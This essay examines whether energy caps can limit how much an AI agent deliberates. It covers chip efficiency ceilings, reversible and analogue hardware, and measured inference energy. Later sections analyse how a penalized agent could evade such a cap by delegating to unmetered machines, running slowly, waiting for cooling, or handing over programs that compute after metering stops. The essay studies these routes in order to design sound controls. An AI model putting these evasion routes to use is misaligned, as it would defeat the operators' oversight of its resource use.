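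Between 1946 and 2000, the number of operations per joule doubled about every 1.5 years, a 70-billion-fold improvement overall. Since then it has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 207-fold improvement starting in 2023 would take 21 years. By late 2026, chips would be a little over twice as efficient as the H100 generation and would still need to improve by a factor of about 95.

Transistors no longer provide most of the gains in energy efficiency. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM's latest chip technology is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the one it announced in 2021, and could reach the market within five years. If transistors alone kept improving at that rate, efficiency would double only every six or seven years, so chip designers have to find the rest of the gains elsewhere.

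The factor by which an accelerator's energy efficiency could still improve is 4.7 × 10^15 times its power in watts, divided by its four-bit operations per second. For a 1,000-watt chip that performed 10^16 such operations per second, the factor would be 470. That is higher than the H100's 207 because the assumption about squares counts each of the H100's 16-bit operations as 16 four-bit ones. If halving the number of bits only doubles a chip's speed, each counts as four, and the H100's factor rises to about 820.

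Peak specifications also assume that the chip never waits for data. The H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation at its peak. The per-token figures used by Litowitz and colleagues work out to 1.8 picojoules per operation, and Tkachenko's work out to nearly 8. Mamaluy and colleagues put complete AI systems at 10 to 100 picojoules per operation. That range is 3,000 to 30,000 times the energy per operation at the 16-bit efficiency ceiling, which is about 3.4 femtojoules. Chips can't close all of that gap, because the ceiling doesn't include main memory.

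A fixed cap in joules could therefore come to allow around a hundred times more computation, and perhaps thousands of times more, without any change in the basic technology. The US Department of Energy is aiming for a 100-fold improvement within a decade and 1,000-fold within two, according to Mamaluy and colleagues. More efficient models also increase what an agent can do under a cap. Litowitz and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens between November 2021 and late 2024. Some of that drop came from competition, but smaller models and lower-precision arithmetic also cut the energy used per token.

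### Recovering charge instead of wasting it

Reversible hardware can save far more energy per bit than the Landauer limit, kT ln 2. To reuse the energy in a charged gate, a chip has to lead the charge back out through its circuits, and *RENESIS* (2026) explains that the charge has a path out only if the chip uncomputes the bit. An ordinary chip that discards the bit loses the whole switching energy, which is at least 10,000 times the Landauer limit. This is why engineers are interested in reversible logic even though their chips operate far above that limit.

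The chip also has to raise and lower its voltages gradually, a method called adiabatic switching. If it charges a gate of capacitance C through a resistance R over a time τ much longer than RC, it wastes about

(RC/τ) × CV².

When the switching time τ is ten times RC, the chip wastes about a tenth of CV², compared with half for an abrupt switch. Doubling τ halves the waste. *RENESIS* describes software that converts an ordinary circuit design into a reversible one and calculates whether the energy recovered outweighs the extra wires, leftover outputs and uncomputing. The approach suits repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy.

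The best-known recent attempt is Ice River, a test chip from Vaire Computing, where Frank and Earley work. A resonator circuit on the chip passes energy back and forth like a pendulum, so the voltage rises and falls smoothly. Frank told Science News, in *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, that Ice River is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply of this kind.

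Vaire rates such chips by their recovery factor, which *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines as the energy the logic uses in each cycle divided by the energy it dissipates. An ordinary chip has a recovery factor of 1, and a chip with a factor of R recovers a share 1 − 1/R of the energy.

| | Recovery factor | Energy recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation before the test | 2 | 50% |
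| Array of capacitors on Ice River | 1.77 | 44% |
| Adder on Ice River | 1.41 | 29% |

Quantum Zeitgeist gives these factors in *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, citing a report in EE Times. The adder figure agrees with Science News, which reports that the chip used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Some early coverage gave a higher number. Kahn (2025) reported in May that initial tests pointed to a halving of electricity use, but Clarke explains in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that the 50% came from simulations done before the chip arrived.

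Vaire made only a narrow comparison, between its resonator and a conventional driver that switches the voltage abruptly, on a chip with 22-nanometre features running at 500 megahertz. Today's leading chips have much smaller transistors and run several times faster. Earley told Clarke that the team had deliberately kept the logic simple and unoptimized, with only adders and shift registers (circuits that pass bits along a row). Conventional chips usually improve by a factor of 1.41 in about 16 months. Ice River shows that a chip can recover energy on its own board, but it does not yet show that this is better than buying a newer chip.

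Erik DeBenedictis, who runs another computing company, Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University pointed out to the magazine that adiabatic computing is slow. Because the chips run cooler, more of them can be packed into the same space to make up for this, but the extra chips cost money.

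Vaire planned a second chip that would compete on speed, power and size, but the company's website listed no such chip in late November 2026. In April, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's hardware as a proof of concept. FirstPrinciples, a science publication, reports that Vaire hopes to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. It also reports that reversible chips could in theory be up to 4,000 times as efficient as ordinary ones. A gain that large would take CMOS well past the ceiling Ho and colleagues calculated, but a measured factor of 1.41 is weak evidence for it. Sandia National Laboratories has also made a reversible test chip, according to Sandia News, which describes the chip's type of logic as perfectly adiabatic.

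Superconducting devices get much closer to the Landauer limit, but they need refrigeration. The memory bit that Amir describes stores its value in a tiny whirlpool of current, and its makers claim a million-fold energy advantage over today's chips. Cooling it to −269 °C multiplies the energy by about 75 even with a perfect refrigerator, which would cut the advantage to around 13,000. A real refrigerator would cut it further, and the device is a single memory bit, not a processor.

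### Analogue and probabilistic chips

An analogue chip can multiply numbers without thousands of separate switches. In one scheme that Mamaluy and colleagues discuss, two transistors and a capacitor replace a digital multiplier by moving a controlled amount of charge. They project that machines of this general kind could use 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation, 100 to 10,000 times less than today's AI systems. Reaching that range requires transistors designed for accurate intermediate values, but decades of development have optimized them to be fully on or fully off.

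Probabilistic chips use thermal noise instead of suppressing it. Some AI models create images by drawing many random numbers, which a digital chip has to calculate. A noisy circuit produces randomness without calculating it, and the chip only has to control the odds. Tkachenko cites a design that its makers project would match a graphics processor on an image benchmark with about a ten-thousandth of the energy. Updating a single cell takes about 2 femtojoules, which is still 700,000 times the Landauer limit, although one update may replace many digital steps.

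The devices people have built are much smaller. Tkachenko mentions an eight-cell analogue processor that has done real but tiny calculations, drawing random samples and inverting matrices.

Projections for single cells deserve some suspicion, because digital chips would also look far more efficient if only their logic were counted. Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that the logic in a digital multiplication uses 0.1 to 5 picojoules, while the complete system uses 10 to 100. Memory, wiring and cooling account for the difference. An analogue chip needs them too, along with circuits to convert its signals into digital form and back. If these extras multiplied its energy use by even a factor of 20, a projected 10,000-fold saving would shrink to 500-fold.

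### What would settle the question

The most informative result would be a reversible processor that runs a useful program, such as a language model, at a competitive speed. Its makers would have to measure all the electricity it uses, including for the resonator, memory and cooling, and compare the total with that of the best conventional chip of the same year. A machine that divides the job among many slow chips should count as competitive only if it finishes as quickly as the conventional chip and its makers include the energy used to manufacture the extra chips.

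The effect of reversible computing on an energy cap would depend on how much energy it saved. A reversible processor that used half as much energy as a conventional one would be only a few years ahead of the trend. One that used less than 0.2 femtojoules per four-bit operation, including memory, would beat the likely ceiling on CMOS efficiency, and operators could no longer rely on that ceiling when setting a cap. If conventional chips stopped improving at around a hundred times today's efficiency, and no reversible or analogue rival was on sale, a cap in joules would then correspond to a fairly stable maximum amount of arithmetic.

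## Whether energy use tracks deliberation in today's AI models

Today's hardware uses so much more energy than the physical minimum that an operator can't use thermodynamics to infer how much an agent deliberated from the joules it used. The operator might be able to estimate this from measurements instead. When one server runs one model in the same way throughout, energy use closely tracks the number of tokens. But energy per token can vary sixtyfold on the same server depending on the kind of work, and the number of tokens is an uneven measure of deliberation.

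### Energy per token, per answer and per task

In a paper published by Google, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (864 joules) in May 2025. They metered the power supplies of the machines that run the assistant in Google's data centres, then added cooling and other overheads. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that an average ChatGPT prompt used 0.34 watt-hours, but did not explain what that figure included.

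Neither figure measures how much energy a long deliberation takes. Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranks the models by that average, and reports the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. A prompt that led to unusually long reasoning is therefore counted only as part of its model's average.

Academic benchmarks measure energy use separately for each task. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, metered only the graphics processors (GPUs), which were serving many requests at once. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, metered a whole server. In the table, AIME is a school mathematics competition, and the coding tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems.

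| Model and task | Hardware | Joules per output token | Joules per answer or task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 32B, conversation, reasoning off | one NVIDIA B200 | 0.15 | 95 |
| Qwen 3 32B, science questions, reasoning on | one NVIDIA B200 | 0.31 | 2,192 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, chat at 16 requests per second | server with two RTX PRO 6000s | 0.92 | not reported |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AIME problem, reasoning on | same server | 29.8 | 313,200 |
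| Qwen3.8-27B, coding task as an agent | same server | 58.4 | 2,989,000 |

The two models are similar in size, with 32 and 27 billion parameters, yet the highest energy figure per token is almost 400 times the lowest. Litowitz and colleagues used 1.8 joules per token, from the middle of a published range of 0.36 to 7.2 joules. The table includes values below and above that range.

### Turning reasoning on and off

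Many current models have a switch for reasoning, so researchers can compare the same model with and without it. In the best-controlled test, Luo and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B the same problems on the same server, one at a time. The model wrote an average of 10,506 tokens per AIME problem with reasoning on and 5,991 with it off. Turning reasoning on raised the number of tokens by 75% and the energy by 76%. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, both rose by 21%. For this model on this server, measuring energy showed the effect of reasoning as well as counting tokens did.

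However, a model that writes nearly 6,000 tokens per problem with reasoning "off" is presumably still deliberating in its answer.

Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, made the comparison on a larger scale. They tested 86 models on seven benchmarks, measured the GPUs' energy use, and kept requests queued so that the hardware was always busy. In 44 pairs with the same weights and hardware, turning reasoning on multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average. The increase did not differ detectably between a desktop GPU, a workstation GPU and a server with eight GPUs.

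Chung and colleagues report a 23-fold difference for Qwen 3 32B, but they compared reasoning about graduate-level science with ordinary conversation, so the task changed along with the mode. The science answers had 11 times as many tokens, and each token took 2.1 times as much energy. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, energy per token hardly changed. This difference probably comes from how the servers shared their work. When a GPU handles one problem at a time, most of its work involves the model's weights, which are the same size however long the answer gets. A GPU that serves many users also needs memory for each user's text, so longer answers leave room for fewer users.

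More reasoning tokens therefore use more energy on a fixed system. But two different systems, or the same system at two different times, may use equal energy for different amounts of computation.

### Between the model and the meter

To produce a token, a processor reads the model's weights and a record of the preceding text, called the KV cache, from memory, does the arithmetic, and adds the new token to the record. Several things can change how much energy this takes.

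Batching, which means processing many users' requests together, has one of the largest effects on energy use. Yang and Armour reran seven model configurations on an eight-GPU server with one request at a time. Energy per token rose by a factor of 6.6 on average, and by 2.9 to 18.5 in individual cases, because the server produced tokens 11 times more slowly but drew only a third less power.

Idle power matters most for agents that use tools. In the coding tasks that Luo and colleagues ran, the two GPUs together drew about 800 watts while the model was generating text and about 150 watts while it waited for a command or a test to finish. The rest of the server drew about 620 watts on average. If it drew the same amount during the waits, a ten-minute test would use about 460 kilojoules while the model produced nothing, more than the model used to reason through an AIME problem.

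Moving the weights takes much more energy if they don't fit in the GPU's own memory. Yang and Armour ran two large models with 57% and 91% of their weights in the memory of the neighbouring processor. Energy per token was 1.8 to 7.2 times what they expected for similar models that fit. Luo and colleagues found that lowering the power limit on each GPU from 600 to 400 watts did not slow reasoning, because the processors were already waiting for data. At 300 watts, speed fell to a third and energy per token rose to 2.5 times its value at 400 watts. An operator who limits an agent's power could therefore raise its energy use even if its reasoning stayed the same.

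Lowering numerical precision can either reduce or increase measured energy use. In Yang and Armour's tests at full load, storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 cut energy by about 27% and left scores almost unchanged. Chung and colleagues found that 8-bit models handling only 8 to 16 requests at a time used 13% to 56% more energy per token in all seven comparisons, because converting the numbers takes extra steps and small batches don't fully use the faster circuits.

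As an answer gets longer, the model has to refer back to more text for each new token. Yang and Armour let four reasoning models write up to 128,000 tokens and found that the last stretch took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy per token as the first. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, estimate the effect of a long input from a formula fitted to measurements of 13 models. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one extra token takes 0.20 joules after an input of 5,000 tokens and 2.35 joules after 68,000, a typical length for a coding agent. Some of the extra energy goes to computation that a token count misses, but on a shared server, some of it only reflects fewer users sharing the server at once.

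Cooling affects measured energy use less than the choice of which hardware to meter. In Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours, the AI chips account for 0.14, their host computers for 0.06, idle machines for 0.02, and cooling and power conversion for 0.02. The total is 1.7 times the energy of the chips. In the server that Luo and colleagues metered, the GPU sensors did not record 41% to 45% of the energy used, excluding building cooling. Google's data centres need about 9% extra energy for cooling and other overheads. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, which estimates the energy use of commercial models, assumes 45% for an average American data centre. On these figures, moving an agent from a Google data centre to an average American one would raise its measured energy use by a third.

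### The same joules, different amounts of computation

These factors multiply. The average coding task in the experiment by Luo and colleagues produced about 51,000 tokens at 58.4 joules each. The same energy would have produced about 3.2 million chat tokens on the same server at full load.

Readings from different machines vary even more. *AgentStop* (2026) reports that a failed attempt at a SWE-bench task on a consumer device used about 3.0 watt-hours, or 10.8 kilojoules. That is less than 1/270 of the average in Luo and colleagues' study, whose tasks came from the same collection. The smaller figure covers only the machine's processors and comes from a model that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. We can't tell from these readings whether the two agents deliberated to a similar extent.

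Token counts don't reliably show which of two models uses more energy. Yang and Armour found that ranking models by the number of tokens they generate puts 18% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy. Two Google models, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B, generated nearly the same number of tokens with reasoning off, but one used 23 times as much energy as the other. Model size is an even poorer guide. In *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026), a small preliminary study, a model with only 0.8 billion parameters used about ten times as much energy per prompt as similar models because it reasons by default.

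Errors from differences in hardware are easier to manage. The same models used between 0.5 and 2.2 times as much energy on other machines as on Yang and Armour's reference GPU, but their order from lowest to highest energy use stayed almost identical. A conversion factor could correct for most of the variation between machines.

Comparisons across years are harder to correct. Google's median prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to keeping machines busier. Some of the model improvements reduced the amount of arithmetic, for example by activating only the part of a model that a prompt needs. We can't tell from the energy figures whether the assistant also deliberated less.

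Outsiders can't directly measure the energy use of the leading commercial models, so CLEER estimates each model's energy per token from tests of open models that perform similarly. It then assumes the same number of tokens for every model, so its estimates omit the differences in verbosity that someone studying deliberation would want to see.

### Search, repetition and dead ends

Even if an operator could infer the exact number of tokens a model generated from the energy it used, those tokens might not reflect deliberation. A conventional language model does much the same arithmetic for a token of careful argument as for a token of copied text, so an energy meter can't distinguish a proof from filler of similar length.

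There is some evidence that models spend more energy on harder problems. With reasoning on, Qwen3.8-27B used 5.8 times as much energy on an average AIME problem as on an average MATH-500 problem. Because the two sets differ greatly in difficulty, this comparison of averages doesn't establish that an energy reading could identify the harder of two problems from the same set.

Energy is a weaker guide to the quality of the answer. Turning reasoning on raised the average score by a median of 4.5 points across Yang and Armour's 44 pairs, but lowered it in eight. This is partly because their tests cut off long answers, so a model could use energy without delivering a result. The share of answers cut off rose from 3% to 17% with reasoning on. Allowing longer answers raised scores, but the energy required varied widely. For the final doubling of the length limit, one model needed 1 watt-hour for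 each extra point on AIME and another needed 239.

The link nearly disappears across models. Models that solved at least 80% of the AIME problems used from 1.5 to 50 watt-hours per correct answer. On the full set of seven benchmarks, one model with reasoning on scored 77.6 and used 27 times as much energy as another model that scored 79.5 with reasoning off.

*The Reasoning Tax* compares 151 runs and finds that extra tokens help more on problems that need a chain of inferences than on problems that mostly need recall. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) describes tests with reasoning limited to 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens. In at least one case, the shortest limit gave the most correct answers per joule, and most of the energy used by longer reasoning did little to improve accuracy.

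AI agents also do unnecessary work. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) traces excess output in multi-agent coding systems to agents looking up files repeatedly. Ye and colleagues found that most of the tool calls they examined were unnecessary. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compares simple and elaborate ways of organizing the same kind of work. Energy use generally rose with complexity, and the version without agents used the least energy in 11 of 15 combinations of task and hardware. High energy use in an agent system may therefore result from poor organization rather than more deliberation.

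Still, repetition can be useful. A model repeats itself when it checks its answer twice and also when it is stuck in a loop. Telling the two apart requires reading the text or testing what happens when the repeated part is removed.

### Dividing performance by power

Several researchers have proposed ratings that combine performance and energy. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, divides the power a system draws by a weighted sum of its scores on a set of tasks, so a lower figure is better. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) inverts this ratio. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues divide accuracy by joules. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) divides an agent's energy use by the number of goals it achieves, so the rating is undefined for an agent that always fails.

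All of these measure performance relative to the energy used, so a system that recalls a correct answer from training rates better than one that works out the same answer. The table gives an example from Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on AIME problems. They took the accuracy from earlier tests and calculated the energy with their formula.

| Tokens per problem | Problems solved | Joules per problem | Percentage points per kilojoule |
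| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,048 | 3% | 89 | 34 |
| 4,063 | 14% | 299 | 47 |
| 6,978 | 27% | 817 | 33 |
| 9,510 | 38% | 1,472 | 26 |
| 11,896 | 46% | 2,265 | 20 |

The rating is highest when the model solves one problem in seven. It is almost the same at 2,048 tokens as at 6,978, although at 6,978 the model uses nine times as much energy and solves nine times as many problems. The rating alone therefore doesn't show whether the model deliberated briefly or at length. Yang and Armour report score and energy separately because such ratios can favour models that use little energy but perform badly.

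Dividing by power instead of energy also ignores how long a machine runs. Suppose two machines get the same score on tests with no time limit. One draws 400 watts for an hour and the other draws 200 watts for three hours. The second draws half the watts per unit of intelligence but uses 50% more energy.

Perrier also derives a minimum for watts-per-intelligence from the Landauer limit. The derivation assumes that a system's performance can't exceed a fixed multiple of the number of irreversible operations it performs. Perrier justifies this by saying that planning involves merging possible histories and overwriting memory. But a reversible machine can consider a plan and then uncompute it, as Bennett showed, so the derivation assumes the link between thinking and energy that the minimum is supposed to establish.

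### Calibrating a joule reading

To learn anything from energy measurements, an operator must first keep the setup constant by running one model at one precision on known hardware with a fixed power limit. The model must either have the machine to itself or run with a record of how many other requests the machine was serving. The operator also needs to know the input length and how long the agent waited for tools.

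The next step is to run tasks of known length and fit a formula that predicts energy from tokens. *Long Live the Librarian!* describes a simple one that subtracts idle power and separately estimates the energy used for new input, cached input, and output. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues report that an earlier formula had an average error of 1.8% when fitted separately to each model, but 63% when fitted to all 13 models together. Their new formula, which uses one set of coefficients for all 13, had an error of 12%. A calibration for one model is therefore of little use for another unless it accounts for how the two are built.

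Some variation in energy use will remain. In Yang and Armour's tests, repeated runs of the same benchmark typically differed by 7%, and single answers probably vary more, because a model can reach the same result in more or fewer steps. A doubling of an agent's computation should therefore be detectable, but a rise of a few per cent would not be.

So far this only estimates a token count from energy use, and the operator could usually count the tokens directly. Measuring energy adds information when computation doesn't appear as text, as in models that reason latently. If a reading is far higher than expected from the visible tokens, and neither the batch size nor the waiting time explains the difference, the model may be doing computation that the text doesn't show.

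Linking the energy reading to deliberation requires another experiment. The operator could give the model puzzles that need a known number of steps, and control tasks in which it copies or repeats text of the same length. The operator could then stop the reasoning at various points and ask for an answer, to see how much of the reasoning affected the result. If the answer was settled after 3,000 of 10,000 tokens, the later tokens could at most have checked it. With enough such trials, the operator could estimate what share of the energy typically goes into reasoning that changes the agent's choice, and how widely that share varies. The result would hold only for similar tasks, and the operator would have to repeat the experiment after every change of model or serving software.

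## Whether an agent can cut its energy bill without thinking less

A commenter on the forum LessWrong suggested telling a question-answering AI to use no more than 100 kilowatt-hours in total, and could think of no really dangerous way around this limit. One reply was that the AI could stay within the limit by building a new entity that would do the work and bring back the answer. Another was that energy never disappears but spreads out in every direction, so someone first has to decide which energy counts as "consumed".

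The limit is generous even for an agent that strictly obeys it. On the server that Luo and colleagues tested, 100 kilowatt-hours would be enough for about 390 million tokens of chat at full load, or about 120 of their average coding tasks. The larger problem is that an agent that gains by thinking has a reason to do more thinking per joule, or to have another machine use the energy instead.

### Handing the work to another machine

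Suppose a designer meters one server and deducts 0.0002 points per joule. As in the ticket example, evaluating a plan takes 100 joules and plans are worth between 0 and 1. An agent that evaluates plans itself tries five on average and scores 0.8 after the deduction. If it can instead send a 200-token request, at one joule per token, to an unmetered machine that evaluates 10,000 plans, the best plan is worth 0.9999 on average. The deduction for the request is 0.04 points, so the agent scores about 0.96. Delegating gives a higher score as long as the request takes less than about 1,000 joules.

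A higher charge can strengthen an agent's incentive to delegate. If the designer quadruples the charge, the agent scores 0.6 by thinking for itself and 0.84 by delegating, so the advantage of delegating grows from 0.16 to 0.24.

Arbital suggests that a sufficiently advanced person who wanted to avoid unreasonable effort might build an AI because that would be easier than doing the job themselves. Optimization can also spread beyond the agent in smaller ways. Even building a thermostat pushes part of the world towards a chosen temperature, and many plans include a step where asking for the best result is as easy as asking for a good one.

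The obvious answer is to count the energy used by every machine that works for the agent. The outside machine in the example uses a million joules, so the agent would then lose 200 points. Arbital's standard would allow the agent to build a second AI if that AI were as mild as the first.

How practical this is depends on what the agent can reach. If it has no network connection, the operator has to meter only one room. If it buys services over the internet, the operator also needs readings from other companies. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, found no vendor that offers energy monitoring for individual requests. Companies bill for usage, but their bills don't separate electricity from hardware costs. A designer could instead charge the agent for each dollar it spends. Neither an energy charge nor a dollar charge would cover the use of a hacked computer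 or free help from a stranger, so the operator would have to prevent both with ordinary security.

Another answer, which doesn't require measuring energy, is to change how the agent chooses. Arbital describes Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer", which picks at random from, say, the top 1% of possible results instead of aiming for the best one. It has less reason to replace itself with a maximizer, or to build one, than a satisficer, which accepts anything good enough.

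### More thought per joule

Ho and colleagues' central estimate was that conventional chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100. That improvement would cut the energy for one plan in the ticket example from 100 joules to half a joule. If the charge per joule stays the same, the agent then keeps searching until it finds a plan worth at least 0.986, instead of 0.80. The table compares this with the version of the example in which plans have no maximum value and a few are worth far more than the rest.

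| | Plans evaluated, before and after | Joules used, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plans worth at most 1 | 5 and 71 | 500 and 35 |
| No maximum value | 2,500 and 100 million | 250,000 and 50 million |

In the first case, the agent uses 93% less energy while thinking 14 times as much. In the second, it thinks 40,000 times as much and uses 200 times as much energy, even though each plan takes far less energy than before.

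Economists call the second result the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because they made coal worth using for more purposes. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) states that total spending on computing rises after a price cut if demand grows by more than 1% for each 1% off the price. For each 1% off, demand grows by about 0.5% in the ticket example and by about 2% with no maximum value.

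The computing industry shows both effects. According to *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026), the workload of data centres grew by 340% while their energy use grew by only 20% to 70%, so they were doing 2.6 to 3.7 times as much work per joule. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that cheaper computation has consistently encouraged new applications, larger models and heavier use. We can't infer how a single agent would respond to a penalty from how a whole industry responded to prices, but the industry's experience shows that energy use is a poor guide to the growth of computing.

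An agent might also reduce its own energy use. One that writes software well could rewrite the code it runs on, or pass routine steps to a smaller model.

The simplest remedy is to raise the penalty per joule as hardware improves. If the designer multiplies the penalty by 200, to 0.04 points per joule, the agent goes back to evaluating five plans. The designer first has to find out how much efficiency has risen, for example by running the same test tasks before and after each change.

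But the higher rate also applies to everything else the agent does. Lifting a one-kilogram object by a metre takes about 10 joules, which would carry a penalty of 0.002 points at the old rate and 0.4 at the new one. Better motors can't eliminate this penalty, because the energy goes into the object. If a single rate covered all of a robot's energy use, the robot would tend to move less as its processor improved. The designer therefore needs one rate for the processor, which rises over time, and another for the rest of the machine.

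Penalizing an agent for operations instead of joules avoids having to update the rate whenever the chip changes. If evaluating a plan takes 5 × 10^13 arithmetic operations, a penalty of 4 × 10^-16 points per operation comes to 0.02 points on any chip. The penalty also applies to reversible steps, however little heat they release. The agent can still reduce it by finding an algorithm that needs fewer operations.

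An operator also has to trust the count. Whoever controls a machine can tamper with a counter inside it, whereas a power meter can sit outside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that an inspector can convert a building's power use into an approximate number of operations, but can't tell from power alone whether the machines are training an AI or simulating the climate. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) concludes that power readings alone constrain hidden computation only weakly, because the energy per operation varies even on one machine. For an agent on its operator's own server, it makes more sense to charge by the software's count and use the meter as a rough check.

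### Using time instead of energy

A reversible machine releases less heat per step the more slowly it runs, so an agent penalized only for energy use has a reason to run as slowly as its hardware allows. Suppose such a machine can evaluate a plan in one second using 100 joules, or in 100 seconds using one joule. With a penalty of 0.0002 points per joule, the slower speed makes it worthwhile to evaluate 50 plans instead of five. Evaluating all 50 takes 5,000 seconds but uses only 50 joules.

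The designer can also charge for time. At 0.005 points per second, the agent does best at half speed. Each plan then takes two seconds and 50 joules. The agent loses 0.01 points for the time and 0.01 for the energy, or 0.02 points per plan, so it again evaluates five. The designer has to charge for each processor's time separately, because otherwise the agent could run a hundred slow processors side by side.

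This route is mostly closed for now, because no company sells a reversible processor that could run a language model.

### Waiting for the universe to cool

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so an agent with a fixed store of energy might erase more bits if it waited for its surroundings to cool down. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson applied this idea to hypothetical beings who alternate between thinking and hibernating while the universe expands and cools. In each active period they use a fixed share of their remaining energy, say half, so they never run out. Each thought takes less energy than the one before, and Dyson concluded that a finite store could be enough for infinitely many thoughts.

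The scheme works only if the temperature keeps falling towards zero. Astronomers have since found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which implies a minimum temperature. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, put it at 2.67 × 10^-30 kelvin, compared with about 3 kelvin for the background radiation today. Waiting would still multiply the number of erasures per joule by about 10^30. They suggest this as a reason we see no aliens: advanced civilizations may have gathered their resources and gone dormant, or "aestivated", as some animals do in hot weather. Reversible computing wouldn't completely remove the incentive to wait, because even a reversible computer has to correct errors, and clearing the record of each error is an erasure.

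Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, dispute the physics. The argument for waiting assumes that the entropy from erased bits has to go into the background radiation, but today's universe is full of other things that can absorb it. An ideal engine running between a litre of water at 350 kelvin and another at 290 could erase about 4 × 10^24 bits, moving their entropy into the water, before both litres reached 320 kelvin. That number doesn't depend on the temperature of the sky, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. On this account, waiting would help only a civilization that had already taken control of all accessible matter and used up every temperature difference within it.

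The two litres of water contain as much energy at the end as at the start, so a cap on joules drawn from the supply would not cover any of those erasures. Bennett and colleagues also point out that a cooling universe gives a civilization an additional reason to take control of as much matter as it can, so an agent that uses little energy may still be immodest in other ways.

Waiting for the universe to cool is hardly practical for an AI on Earth. By Sandberg and colleagues' figures, the universe takes about 1.4 trillion years to reach its minimum temperature, with the temperature halving about every 14 billion years. An agent could save more energy by moving to a building that is easier to cool, and a deadline or a charge for time would rule out waiting.

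### Counting too much

Counting every joule that anyone uses because of the agent's answer against the agent fails in the opposite way. If someone studies the answer for an hour, their brain uses 72,000 joules at 20 watts, and the agent would lose 14.4 points at the original rate. If the agent designs a factory that draws 10 megawatts for 20 years, the factory will use more than 17 million times the 100 kilowatt-hour limit, so the agent would have to refuse or give an answer that nobody would use.

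One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought that every simple rule either leaves trivial loopholes or holds the AI responsible for a huge share of all the energy in its future. Measuring entropy instead of energy would not help, because entropy spreads through the world in the same way.

A workable compromise would count the energy used by any machine that computes on the agent's behalf, from when the agent receives the question until it delivers the answer. The agent could still avoid part of the count by delivering a program that computes the answer after measurement ends. The operator would have to reject answers that need much further computation, or count the energy used for that computation too.

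Another objection in the discussion was that checking the AI's energy use also takes energy, and so does checking the check. This seems less serious, because for many search methods one can calculate an upper limit on energy use in advance. For example, a program that may evaluate at most 500 plans, at no more than 100 joules each, can't use more than 50,000 joules on them.

### When a harmful plan takes little thought

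Even a boundary with no gaps limits only how much the agent thinks. Arbital warns that an agent could, without trying very hard, find a plan that turns the galaxies into pink cars.

The ticket example can show how much protection less thinking gives. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is catastrophic, and the catastrophic plans all score above 0.99 because they ignore something the designer forgot to include. An agent that accepts the first plan scoring at least 0.8 chooses from the top fifth, so its chance of picking a catastrophic plan is 0.5%. After the 200-fold improvement in hardware, it chooses from the top 1.4%, and the chance rises to 7%. Keeping the agent from thinking more would prevent most of that 7% risk. But an agent that takes the first plan it considers, whatever its score, still has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and no energy charge can reduce that.

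The result also depends on which plans are harmful. If harmful plans are as common among mediocre plans as among excellent ones, the agent has a 0.1% chance of choosing one however long it thinks. An energy penalty is worth having if extreme plans are the dangerous ones, but the designer needs a separate safeguard against harmful plans that the agent can find with little thinking.

### Cutting off the electricity

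Energy caps have also attracted interest as a safety measure for the whole industry. The argument in 2026 is that the largest AI systems need big, visible sites with grid connections and permits, which companies can't move or copy as they can software. Governments could require the owners to disclose what runs there, make additional power conditional on safety checks, and keep the ability to cut supply in an emergency. These measures might still work if software controls failed. The monitoring part has some technical support. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same team that found that power readings only weakly limit hidden computation, reports that a modest meter at the site can detect most large training runs.

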